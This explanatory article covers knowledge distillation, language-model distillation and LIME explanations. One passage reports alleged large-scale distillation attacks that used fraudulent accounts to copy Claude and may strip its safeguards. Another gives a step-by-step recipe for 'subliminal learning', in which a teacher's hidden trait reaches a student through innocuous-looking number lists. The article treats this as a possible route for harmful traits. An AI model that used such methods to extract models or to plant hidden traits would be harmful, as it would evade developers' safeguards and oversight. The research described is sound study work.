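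The first row shows that a student can be more accurate than its teacher without matching it. The two disagreed on 13.5% of the reviews. The accuracies imply that the student was right and the teacher wrong on about 7.3% of all reviews, and the reverse on about 6.3%, so a perfect copy of the teacher would have been less accurate than this student.

Copying a single network more faithfully may not make a student of the same design more accurate, because some of the teacher's mistakes are accidents of one training run. An ensemble averages out many of these accidents, so its answers are better to copy. On CIFAR-100, using more artificial images raised the student's fidelity with either kind of teacher, but accuracy rose slightly with an ensemble of three networks and fell with a single network. Even with ensembles, the most faithful student was not always the most accurate, but its probabilities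 were always the closest match to how often it was right.

### Why the students did not match

The size of the students could not explain their low fidelity, since many had the same design as their teachers and could have matched them exactly with the same weights. When the teacher was an ensemble, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Stanton and colleagues got similar results with another type of image network, so the ResNet design was not the cause either.

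The transfer set was another possible cause. The researchers tried rotating, recolouring and blending the images, but the best method reached only the 86% mentioned above, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and mirror images at a temperature of 4. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers made the students less faithful and less accurate. Unrealistic queries had also lowered TREPAN's fidelity.

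They also split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained the teacher on one half. Students that learned from the teacher's answers to the other half agreed with the teacher more often than students trained on the teacher's half, but they were less accurate. Using both halves gave students both advantages, but they still agreed with the teacher only about 85% of the time.

When the transfer set consisted of heavily altered images, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only about 60% of that set, even though the student had trained on those images. More varied images gave the student more information about the teacher's behavior, but also made the teacher's answers harder for the student to match. In a simpler experiment with 20-layer networks, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

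A perfect solution existed, because the student could have had the teacher's weights. To see whether training could find it, the researchers started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final ones:

starting weights = λ × teacher's weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a different and worse solution. At 0.375, it reached the teacher's solution and nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the weights that the teacher had before its own training made no difference to fidelity. The researchers concluded that optimisation was the main obstacle, because ordinary training doesn't find the matching weights unless it starts close to them. This is strong evidence for the 20-layer networks, but the test can't be repeated for an ensemble's student, because nobody knows a perfect solution to start near.

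### Fidelity studies since 2021

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues found a closer connection between fidelity and accuracy by varying the amount of training data. They trained teachers on a full data set and students of the same design on some or all of it. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a network trained on the correct labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and distillation added 25.5 percentage points. With the full set, the network reached 74.4%, and distillation added only 2.1 points. Students that gained more accuracy from distillation also tended to show a larger increase in agreement with the teacher, compared with a network trained on labels alone. Agreement never reached 100%, so the students evidently benefited from becoming more like the teacher without having to match it completely.

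The same experiments tested whether soft targets help only because they are soft. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others, which discourages overconfidence but gives no information about which classes are similar. On a tenth of CIFAR-100, it added only 0.4 points. Replacing the teacher's soft targets with its most probable class also reduced the gain from distillation, which supports Hinton and colleagues' view that the small probabilities matter.

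Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) were more sceptical in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sounds and text, and compared students with two kinds of control. The first had the same starting weights as the teacher and learned only from the correct labels, in a different order. The second was distilled from a useless teacher that gave every class the same probability. In several experiments the second control was the most accurate model, so better accuracy after distillation does not prove that the student learned anything from its teacher.

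Their results on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, suggest that distillation leads to more copying when the teacher's probabilities differ from the correct labels. The first teacher had classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with great confidence, so its probabilities were almost the same as the labels. Distillation reduced disagreement only from 15.3% to 15.1%. The researchers then trained another teacher on altered images, which made it less certain about the training data but more accurate on new images. With this teacher, distillation reduced disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%.

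Most of the new agreement was on the teacher's mistakes. When the second teacher was wrong, its students gave the same wrong answer about 12 percentage points more often than the best control did. When it was right, the overall figures imply a rise of only about 3 points. Mason-Williams and colleagues found this imbalance whenever copying was substantial, and warned that distillation could spread a teacher's harmful errors. Part of the imbalance may arise because accurate networks already agree on most of the cases that one of them gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. The copied mistakes did not lower these students' overall accuracy, which was 64.2%, against 64.0% for the control trained on labels. With 200 classes, a student can copy the teacher's wrong answer without losing accuracy if it would otherwise have given a different wrong answer.

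Differences in setup explain some of the apparent conflict between these findings and those of Lanzillotta and colleagues. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained students on the same data as their teachers and mostly kept the temperature at 1. Under those conditions, a confident teacher's probabilities add little to the correct labels. In the experiments with scarce data, the teacher had been trained on many images that the student had not, and a high temperature made its probabilities convey more of what it had learned from them.

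In a recent particle physics study, students copied their teachers' mistakes and still became much better. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained networks to recognise which sprays of particles, called jets, come from top quarks. Across all 30 pairings of six teachers with five types of student, distillation reduced the KL divergence between teacher and student, by more than half on average. The students also repeated more of their teachers' false alarms than the same networks did when trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a false jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

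However, distillation removed many more false alarms than it added. One student, set to accept half of the real top-quark jets, let through one false jet in 393 without a teacher and one in 604 after learning from the strongest teacher. The student's size also mattered more than in Stanton and colleagues' experiments. Distillation brought a student of the same type with only about 1,200 parameters no closer to its teacher and did not improve its accuracy. The study covers one task with two classes, so its students could not swap one wrong answer for another.

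Researchers still disagree about how much of distillation's benefit comes from copying. It seems to depend on how much information the teacher's outputs add to the labels, and on whether the student is large enough to learn it. For language-model students, too, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance. No general standard exists for reporting what a student loses in distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers should report the losses that matter for a student's intended use, and that a test score close to the teacher's is not enough to show success.

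## Distilling language models: which questions are asked and what is passed on

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At every step, it uses the prompt and everything written so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Writing a 500-token reply is therefore a series of 500 classifications, so a developer can distil a language model much as Hinton and colleagues distilled their classifiers.

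### Learning from probabilities or from text

In probability-based distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which are the soft targets of a language model. For a prompt x and a text y of L tokens, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give a loss equivalent to this:

loss = (1/L) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

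Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token n, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Text-only distillation uses just the teacher's writing. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the replies, and trains the student to give a high probability to each token in them:

loss = −(1/L) Σₙ log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the teacher has written "Thank you for your" and gives the next word a 49.5% chance of being "help", 49.5% of being "time" and 1% of being "banana". Probability-based distillation passes on all three numbers, whereas a single reply shows only one of the three words. But if the developer collects 1,000 randomly sampled replies with this opening, about 495 will continue with "time", and a student trained on them will learn roughly the same probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines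 Lab, explains that training on sampled text has the same objective on average as training on the probabilities.

Like TREPAN, text-only distillation requires only query access, not the teacher's weights or probabilities. Each reply supplies many labelled cases, since every token shows what the teacher wrote after a particular context. However, while TREPAN could generate every feature of every input, the developer here chooses only the prompt, and the teacher's own writing determines the rest of each context.

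### Copying through public interfaces

AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In the same statement, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

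The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. The legal position is uncertain. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether such copying is theft if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs.

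Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. These allegations and estimates come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute and from its government.

Anthropic also argued that unauthorised copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping people develop bioweapons. This could be partly because a copier who asks only about mathematics and programming will collect few refusals for the student to learn from.

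### When the student writes for itself

A student trained on its teacher's texts learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it reaches a context unlike those in its training, and further mistakes become more likely. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each token of straying from familiar kinds of text. The chance that it hasn't strayed is 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500.

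Craven's elevator tree, built from situations that arose while the network was in control, had the same weakness. Around 2010, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy for such problems called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels the resulting situations, and the learner trains on those labels.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this idea to language models. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply to each prompt. The teacher then calculates its own next-token probabilities at every position in that reply, and the training program moves the student's probabilities closer to them. The slightly changed student writes the next replies. The loss is

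loss = average over prompts x, and over replies y written by the student, of (1/L) Σₙ D(p_T, p_S at token n)

where D is a measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The usual choices are the two directions of the KL divergence:

forward KL = Σᵥ p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

reverse KL = Σᵥ p_S(v) log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

The choice matters because a small student may not be able to match the teacher exactly. Suppose the student in the "Thank you for your" example can reach only one of these two states:

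| Student | "help" | "time" | "banana" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.26 | 0.59 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, which covers both of the teacher's likely words but writes "banana" almost a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student, which writes sensible text but hardly ever uses "time". This is because forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so missing one of the teacher's likely words raises it a lot. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so it rises mainly when the student writes words the teacher would avoid.

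Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice of divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL worked much better for training students to follow general instructions, while forward KL did well on school arithmetic problems. Their teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and their students had between 77 million and 800 million. On average, the students' gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times those from earlier distillation methods on summarising, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

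### Mathematics with fewer computing hours

Several major developers now use on-policy distillation, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as examples. The Qwen team compared it with reinforcement learning, which in this setting rewards a student for reaching the right final answer. Both methods started from students that had already learned from a teacher's texts. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems:

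| Training | Problems solved | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The teacher's probabilities give the student feedback on every token, while grading only the final answer gives one piece of feedback for the whole solution.

The lab then ran a similar experiment with a student of 8 billion parameters. Text-only distillation on 400,000 prompts brought it to 60%, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised it to 70%. Extending the earlier trend, the lab estimated that text-only distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the computation if the teacher's texts already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. These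 savings depend on the trend continuing, and the scores measure accuracy, not fidelity to the teacher.

In one of the lab's examples, the student had to work out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, and it treated the problem as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because the teacher would also have given it a high probability after that reasoning. Close agreement at one token therefore doesn't mean the teacher would have given the same answer to the original question.

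TREPAN also used the current copy to choose its queries, by working on the leaf with the largest estimated share of disagreements. On-policy distillation doesn't target disagreements this way, because it samples whatever the student tends to write, including passages on which the student and teacher already agree. But the student really produces these passages, whereas some of TREPAN's generated inputs could never occur. The source of the queries also affected fidelity in Craven's experiments, but for a model that generates text, the most relevant queries depend on the copy and change as it learns.

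This form of the method requires the teacher to supply probabilities for text that another model wrote. A copier can't use it through an ordinary chat interface, which returns only written replies.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that the training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

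1. Tell a chat model in its system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, that it loves a particular animal, such as wolves.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about wolves.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

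The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Among students trained and tested with the model's standard system prompt, the highest figure was 50.4%. But when the researchers left that prompt out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When both training and testing used a prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT, the highest figure was 97.9%.

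They trained most of their students with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-1 correction has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. The effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that LoRA was responsible. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no effect when they trained all the weights of three models.

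*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) challenged the conclusion about LoRA by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. The effect weakened steadily as the rank rose, and a student with all its weights trainable named the cat only 3% of the time. But penalties that kept the corrections small produced a strong effect even at high ranks, and training all the weights also passed on the preference when there was far more data. The cause therefore seems to be a limit on how freely the student can change, and LoRA is only one way to impose that limit. The 87% is close to a best case, because the group reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference.

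Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers about animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, therefore trained control students in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference, and counted only the difference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used another kind of control, a teacher that hated cats. They asked students which animals they loved and hated, and counted the answers that named a cat:

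| Model | Animal it loves | Animal it hates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of a teacher that loves cats | 42% | 0% |
| Students of a teacher that hates cats | 39% | 20% |

The 20% comes almost entirely from one of three students, which named a cat in 60% of its answers. In this experiment, the students mainly picked up the topic of cats from the numbers, not the teacher's feelings about them. But when the topic was the colour crimson, students of a teacher that loved it named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

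### Teachers and students with different origins

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting points, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required. Tang and colleagues tested this with two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in their random starting weights or in their training data. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every comparable control:

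| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |

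Even the lowest of these shares was far above chance. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is much stronger with one. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models appeared only after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The same group replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number came first in a reply. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

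On-policy distillation passed on preferences too, in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The students wrote the training text themselves, and the researchers removed any text that mentioned the preferred animal. But the teacher's probabilities, which served as soft targets, still contained direct clues. The teacher ranked words related to the animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss sharply reduced the effect, although some of it remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

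### Why a shared start has this effect

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student's first training step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a related derivation, and the main idea takes only a few lines. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On the queries used for distillation, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J Δ_T, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the loss is half the squared difference, one step of size η changes the student's weights by

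Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's overall change, whatever the queries are about. If the teacher's change was one small step that reduced its loss on some task, the student's step cannot increase that loss, to a first approximation. The guarantee no longer holds if the two models have different starting weights, because much of the difference between their outputs then has nothing to do with the teacher's training.

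The guarantee applies to the student's change as a whole, so individual weights can still move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. Suppose the models have two weights and the distilled output is their sum. Training has changed the teacher's weights by 2 and −1, so its sum is 1 higher than the student's. With η at 0.1, the student raises both weights by 0.1. The dot product of the two changes is positive (2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1), even though the student's second weight rose while the teacher's fell. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the theorem covers only steps near the shared start and doesn't guarantee alignment throughout training.

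Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the first ten. The student, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% by chance, although it had never trained on a digit.

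On about 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed very slightly towards better digit classification. When the researchers removed that small component from those updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the three extra outputs just as closely. Two students can therefore have almost the same measured fidelity on the transfer set and differ greatly on inputs outside it.

According to Li and colleagues, noise also transfers this hidden skill better than real images do, because it affects more of the features that the two sets of outputs share. By contrast, unrealistic inputs made Craven's trees and Stanton and colleagues' student models less faithful. A TREPAN tree shares no weights with its network, so its agreement on untested inputs can't come from this mechanism. A student that starts from its teacher's weights may agree with the teacher about things that no query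 mentioned, such as digits, wolves or something more harmful, so its developers have to test for each such trait directly.

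## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Distillation produces models that take less computation to run but are usually no easier to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) returned to readable copies in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains one prediction at a time. It alters the input in many ways, records the original model's answers, and fits a simple model to them. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, the explanation might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the original as a black box, as TREPAN does.

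### The case for going local

In a companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue for explaining single predictions. They cite TREPAN as an example of approximating a whole black box with a readable model, and argue that such global explanations are often either unreadable or too simple to represent the original. For example, no short set of rules could cover the vocabulary of a model that judges whether sentences are positive or negative, but it is easy to explain why the model calls "This is not bad" positive.

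Craven's results give this argument mixed support. His promoter trees were neither short nor very faithful, but small trees reproduced most of the heart-disease and elevator networks' decisions. Craven and Shavlik described their trees as comprehensible and highly faithful.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not measure the fidelity or readability of any TREPAN tree, so they support their "often" only by argument. That argument is more convincing for text and images than for the problems Craven studied. His models used at most 69 features, while a text classifier may use thousands of words.

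The goal of explaining single cases also predates LIME. Craven had listed it among the reasons for wanting readable models, and a TREPAN tree explains each prediction by the path the case follows through the tree. LIME differed by fitting a separate model for every case. This can help even when a good global copy exists. A tree with 96% fidelity may still disagree with the original model about most patients who resemble one unusual patient, because such patients are rare.

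### Switching words and patches off

LIME first describes the input in terms that people can understand, which may differ from the features the model uses. A text becomes a list of its distinct words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. Even if the model turns words into long lists of numbers, the explanation still refers to words. For an image, LIME uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Each patch is marked 1 if it is unchanged and 0 if LIME has turned it grey.

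LIME then makes altered versions of the input by switching parts off at random. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, and removes s of those words at random, deleting every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). The original model scores each shortened text, usually by giving the probability of one class. By default, LIME does this 5,000 times.

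Versions closer to the original input count for more. If x is the input and z an altered version, the weight of z is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. For text, D is the cosine distance, which works out as 1 − √(1 − s/d) when s of the d words are missing. The software's default for text makes σ² equal to 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. A text that has lost a tenth of its words then gets a weight of 0.98, and one that has lost nine-tenths gets 0.02. A text that has lost half still gets 0.50, so the "local" region is fairly wide.

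Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the original model's score for an altered version, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes that version, and L adds up the weighted squared errors. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, which for a tree could be its depth. Ribeiro and colleagues focused on linear models, which give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words present. They let the user set a maximum number of words, K, and made Ω infinite for any model that used more.

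Finding the best K words exactly would mean trying every set of K words, and a review with 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion sets of ten. So LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. A strong penalty keeps them all at zero, and words enter the model as the penalty weakens. K-Lasso picks the first K words to enter, then drops the penalty and fits their weights by least squares.

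The documentation for the lime software package describes somewhat different defaults. If K is 6 or less, the package adds the most useful words one at a time. Otherwise it fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. In both cases it uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly.

For tabular data such as patient records, the package draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and spread in the training data, and draws categories at their training frequencies. This resembles TREPAN's sampling and shares its weakness of ignoring dependencies between features. By default, the numerical values centre on the average patient instead of the patient whose diagnosis needs explaining, so only the weights π make the fit local.

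LIME's computing time depends mainly on the original model. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. LIME repeats this work for each new case, so explaining the diagnoses of all 303 of Craven's heart patients would take about 1.5 million queries.

### A review of three words

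Suppose a model scores how likely a review is to be positive, and the review is "not bad overall". The model ignores "overall". It gives 0.9 if both "not" and "bad" are present, 0.3 for "not" without "bad", 0.1 for "bad" without "not", and 0.5 if both are missing. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses each of the eight possible versions once, with the default weights for text:

| Version | Weight π | Model's score f | Fitted score g | Error f − g |
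|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad overall | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.819 | 0.081 |
| not bad | 0.764 | 0.900 | 0.811 | 0.089 |
| not overall | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.450 | −0.150 |
| bad overall | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.250 | −0.150 |
| not | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.442 | −0.142 |
| bad | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.242 | −0.142 |
| overall | 0.240 | 0.500 | −0.119 | 0.619 |
| (no words) | 0.0003 | 0.500 | −0.127 | 0.627 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted squared error is

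g = −0.127 + 0.569 (not) + 0.369 (bad) + 0.008 (overall)

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the full review, this gives −0.127 + 0.569 + 0.369 + 0.008 = 0.819. In a least-squares fit, the weighted errors must cancel out, both over all the versions and over those that contain any one word. For "not", the sum is

1 × 0.081 + 0.764 × 0.089 − 0.764 × 0.150 − 0.240 × 0.142 ≈ 0

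and the other sums also come to zero, apart from rounding.

The explanation correctly gives "bad" a positive weight for this review, because removing "bad" when "not" is present lowers the model's score from 0.9 to 0.3. For the review "bad overall", LIME would give the same word a weight of −0.4, and that linear model would fit the scores exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that local explanations can conflict in this way when a model uses a feature differently in different contexts. In their example, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad" when a neural network classified "This is not bad" as positive.

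The weights also depend on how often each version of the text is sampled. The sampling that Mardaoui and Garreau describe always removes at least one word, although the package also includes the original text once. With thousands of samples drawn this way, the three weights would settle near 0.39, 0.19 and −0.18. LIME would then show "overall" as counting against the review, although the model ignores it. The short text exaggerates the problem. For models based on whether certain words are present, Mardaoui and Garreau showed that irrelevant words' weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d when σ is large.

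### LIME's own measure of fidelity

Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that a linear model may fit badly even close to the input. They proposed estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered versions and showing the result to the user. The lime package returns an estimate of this kind, called R². In its weighted form it is

R² = 1 − Σ π (f − g)² / Σ π (f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the model's scores. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. This measures agreement between scores, so an R² of 0.9 doesn't mean that the two models choose the same class 90% of the time.

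In the three-word example, the best explanation that uses only "not" has an R² of 0.46. Adding "bad" raises it to 0.69, and adding "overall" as well doesn't raise it further. The remaining error comes from the interaction between "not" and "bad", which a sum of separate weights cannot represent. As with Craven's promoter trees, a larger copy of the same form would not help much. Fitting a simple copy around one prediction makes it more likely to fit, but doesn't remove the trade-off between size and fidelity.

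The companion paper suggests several uses for the estimate. A program could add words until the fit is good enough, choose between a linear model and a tree, or show an explanation only if it is accurate.

The estimate does not meet Craven's standard of testing on held-out real cases, because it reuses the samples that determined the weights, and those samples are artificial.

Reusing the samples probably inflates the score only a little with thousands of samples and about ten weights, unless π is close to zero for most samples. The bigger problem is that the samples are artificial. Customers do not write reviews with half the words missing at random, so a good fit to such texts may be weak evidence of how the model treats real ones. The documentation for eli5, another implementation of LIME, warns that a high score on generated data may only mean that the data are too easy and uniform.

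Craven's test is hard to apply directly to a text explanation because the explanation has weights only for the words in one review, and hardly any other real review uses only those words. For patient records, a developer could compare the two models on similar real patients, but would first have to decide how similar they must be. Testing on new altered inputs would be easier and would remove the bias from reusing the samples, but it would still depend on artificial cases.

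### Finding the features a model really uses

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME's fidelity on models whose important features they already knew. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, training on 1,600 from each set and testing on the other 400. They built a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a decision tree, each using at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to produce a ten-word explanation of each test prediction and counted how many of the words used by the classifier appeared in it. They did not report R² in their experiments.

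LIME found more than 90% of these words on average for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A greedy method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing one word often doesn't change a tree's prediction, so the method had little basis for choosing which word to remove. An older method called Parzen, which approximates the whole classifier and then measures how sensitive that approximation is to each word, also found far fewer words than LIME.

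This is a narrower test of fidelity than Craven's. An explanation could list every important word with the wrong sign and still score 100%, and adding words that the classifier ignored would not lower the score. The test also works only on models simple enough for people to see which words they use, while LIME is meant to explain models that are not.

Another experiment used more complicated classifiers, including a forest of 1,000 trees. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features "untrustworthy". A prediction deserved trust if it stayed the same after they removed all those features from the review. They gave only the explanation to a short program that simulated a user. The program removed the untrustworthy features from LIME's linear model and classed the prediction as trustworthy if the linear model's answer did not change.

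Over 100 runs, LIME's simulated users judged more accurately than those using the greedy method, Parzen or randomly chosen words, for all four types of classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues presented this as a test of trust, but it also tests fidelity, because the simulated user is right when the linear model correctly predicts how the original model will respond to a particular change. This test is closer to Craven's idea of fidelity than a list of words is, although the changed reviews are again artificial.

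### Showing a few explanations for a whole model

A person who has to decide whether to use a model needs to know about more than one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which explains many cases and selects a few for the user to read. It first gives each word j an importance score:

I(j) = √( Σᵢ |W(i, j)| )

where W(i, j) is the weight of word j in the explanation of case i. A word with a weight of 0.4 in one explanation scores 0.63, and a word with the same weight in four explanations scores 1.26. SP-LIME then picks cases one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown. This simple procedure is certain to cover at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection would cover.

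The selection gives a broader view of the model but isn't a global surrogate. It provides no rule for predicting the model's output for a new case, so nobody can measure its fidelity the way Craven measured a tree's.

To test whether these selections help with choosing a model, the researchers added ten artificial features to the review data. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both, so any model that learned to use it would do worse. They then trained pairs of small random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least 5% on the test data. Simulated users marked as untrustworthy any artificial features they saw in the explanations, then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. SP-LIME led to the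 right choice more often than any other method, and its advantage over showing LIME explanations of random cases was largest when users saw only a few explanations.

### Tests with people

Unlike Craven, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to do something with the explanations, which tests whether they are useful.

Two of their experiments used messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. A support vector machine sorted the messages with 94.0% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers trained another version after removing many such words by hand, and tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects:

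| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the held-out messages would have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers recruited people without expertise in machine learning through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw six messages, with an explanation of up to six words for each classifier's prediction, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers tested each combination of explanation method and way of choosing messages with 100 people.

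Most people chose correctly with every combination. LIME did better than the greedy method, and choosing messages with SP-LIME worked better than choosing them at random. The greedy method's success is a reason not to assume that a useful explanation is faithful to the model. The method had found few of the decision trees' important words, but here it only had to show enough suspicious words to make people doubt the classifier.

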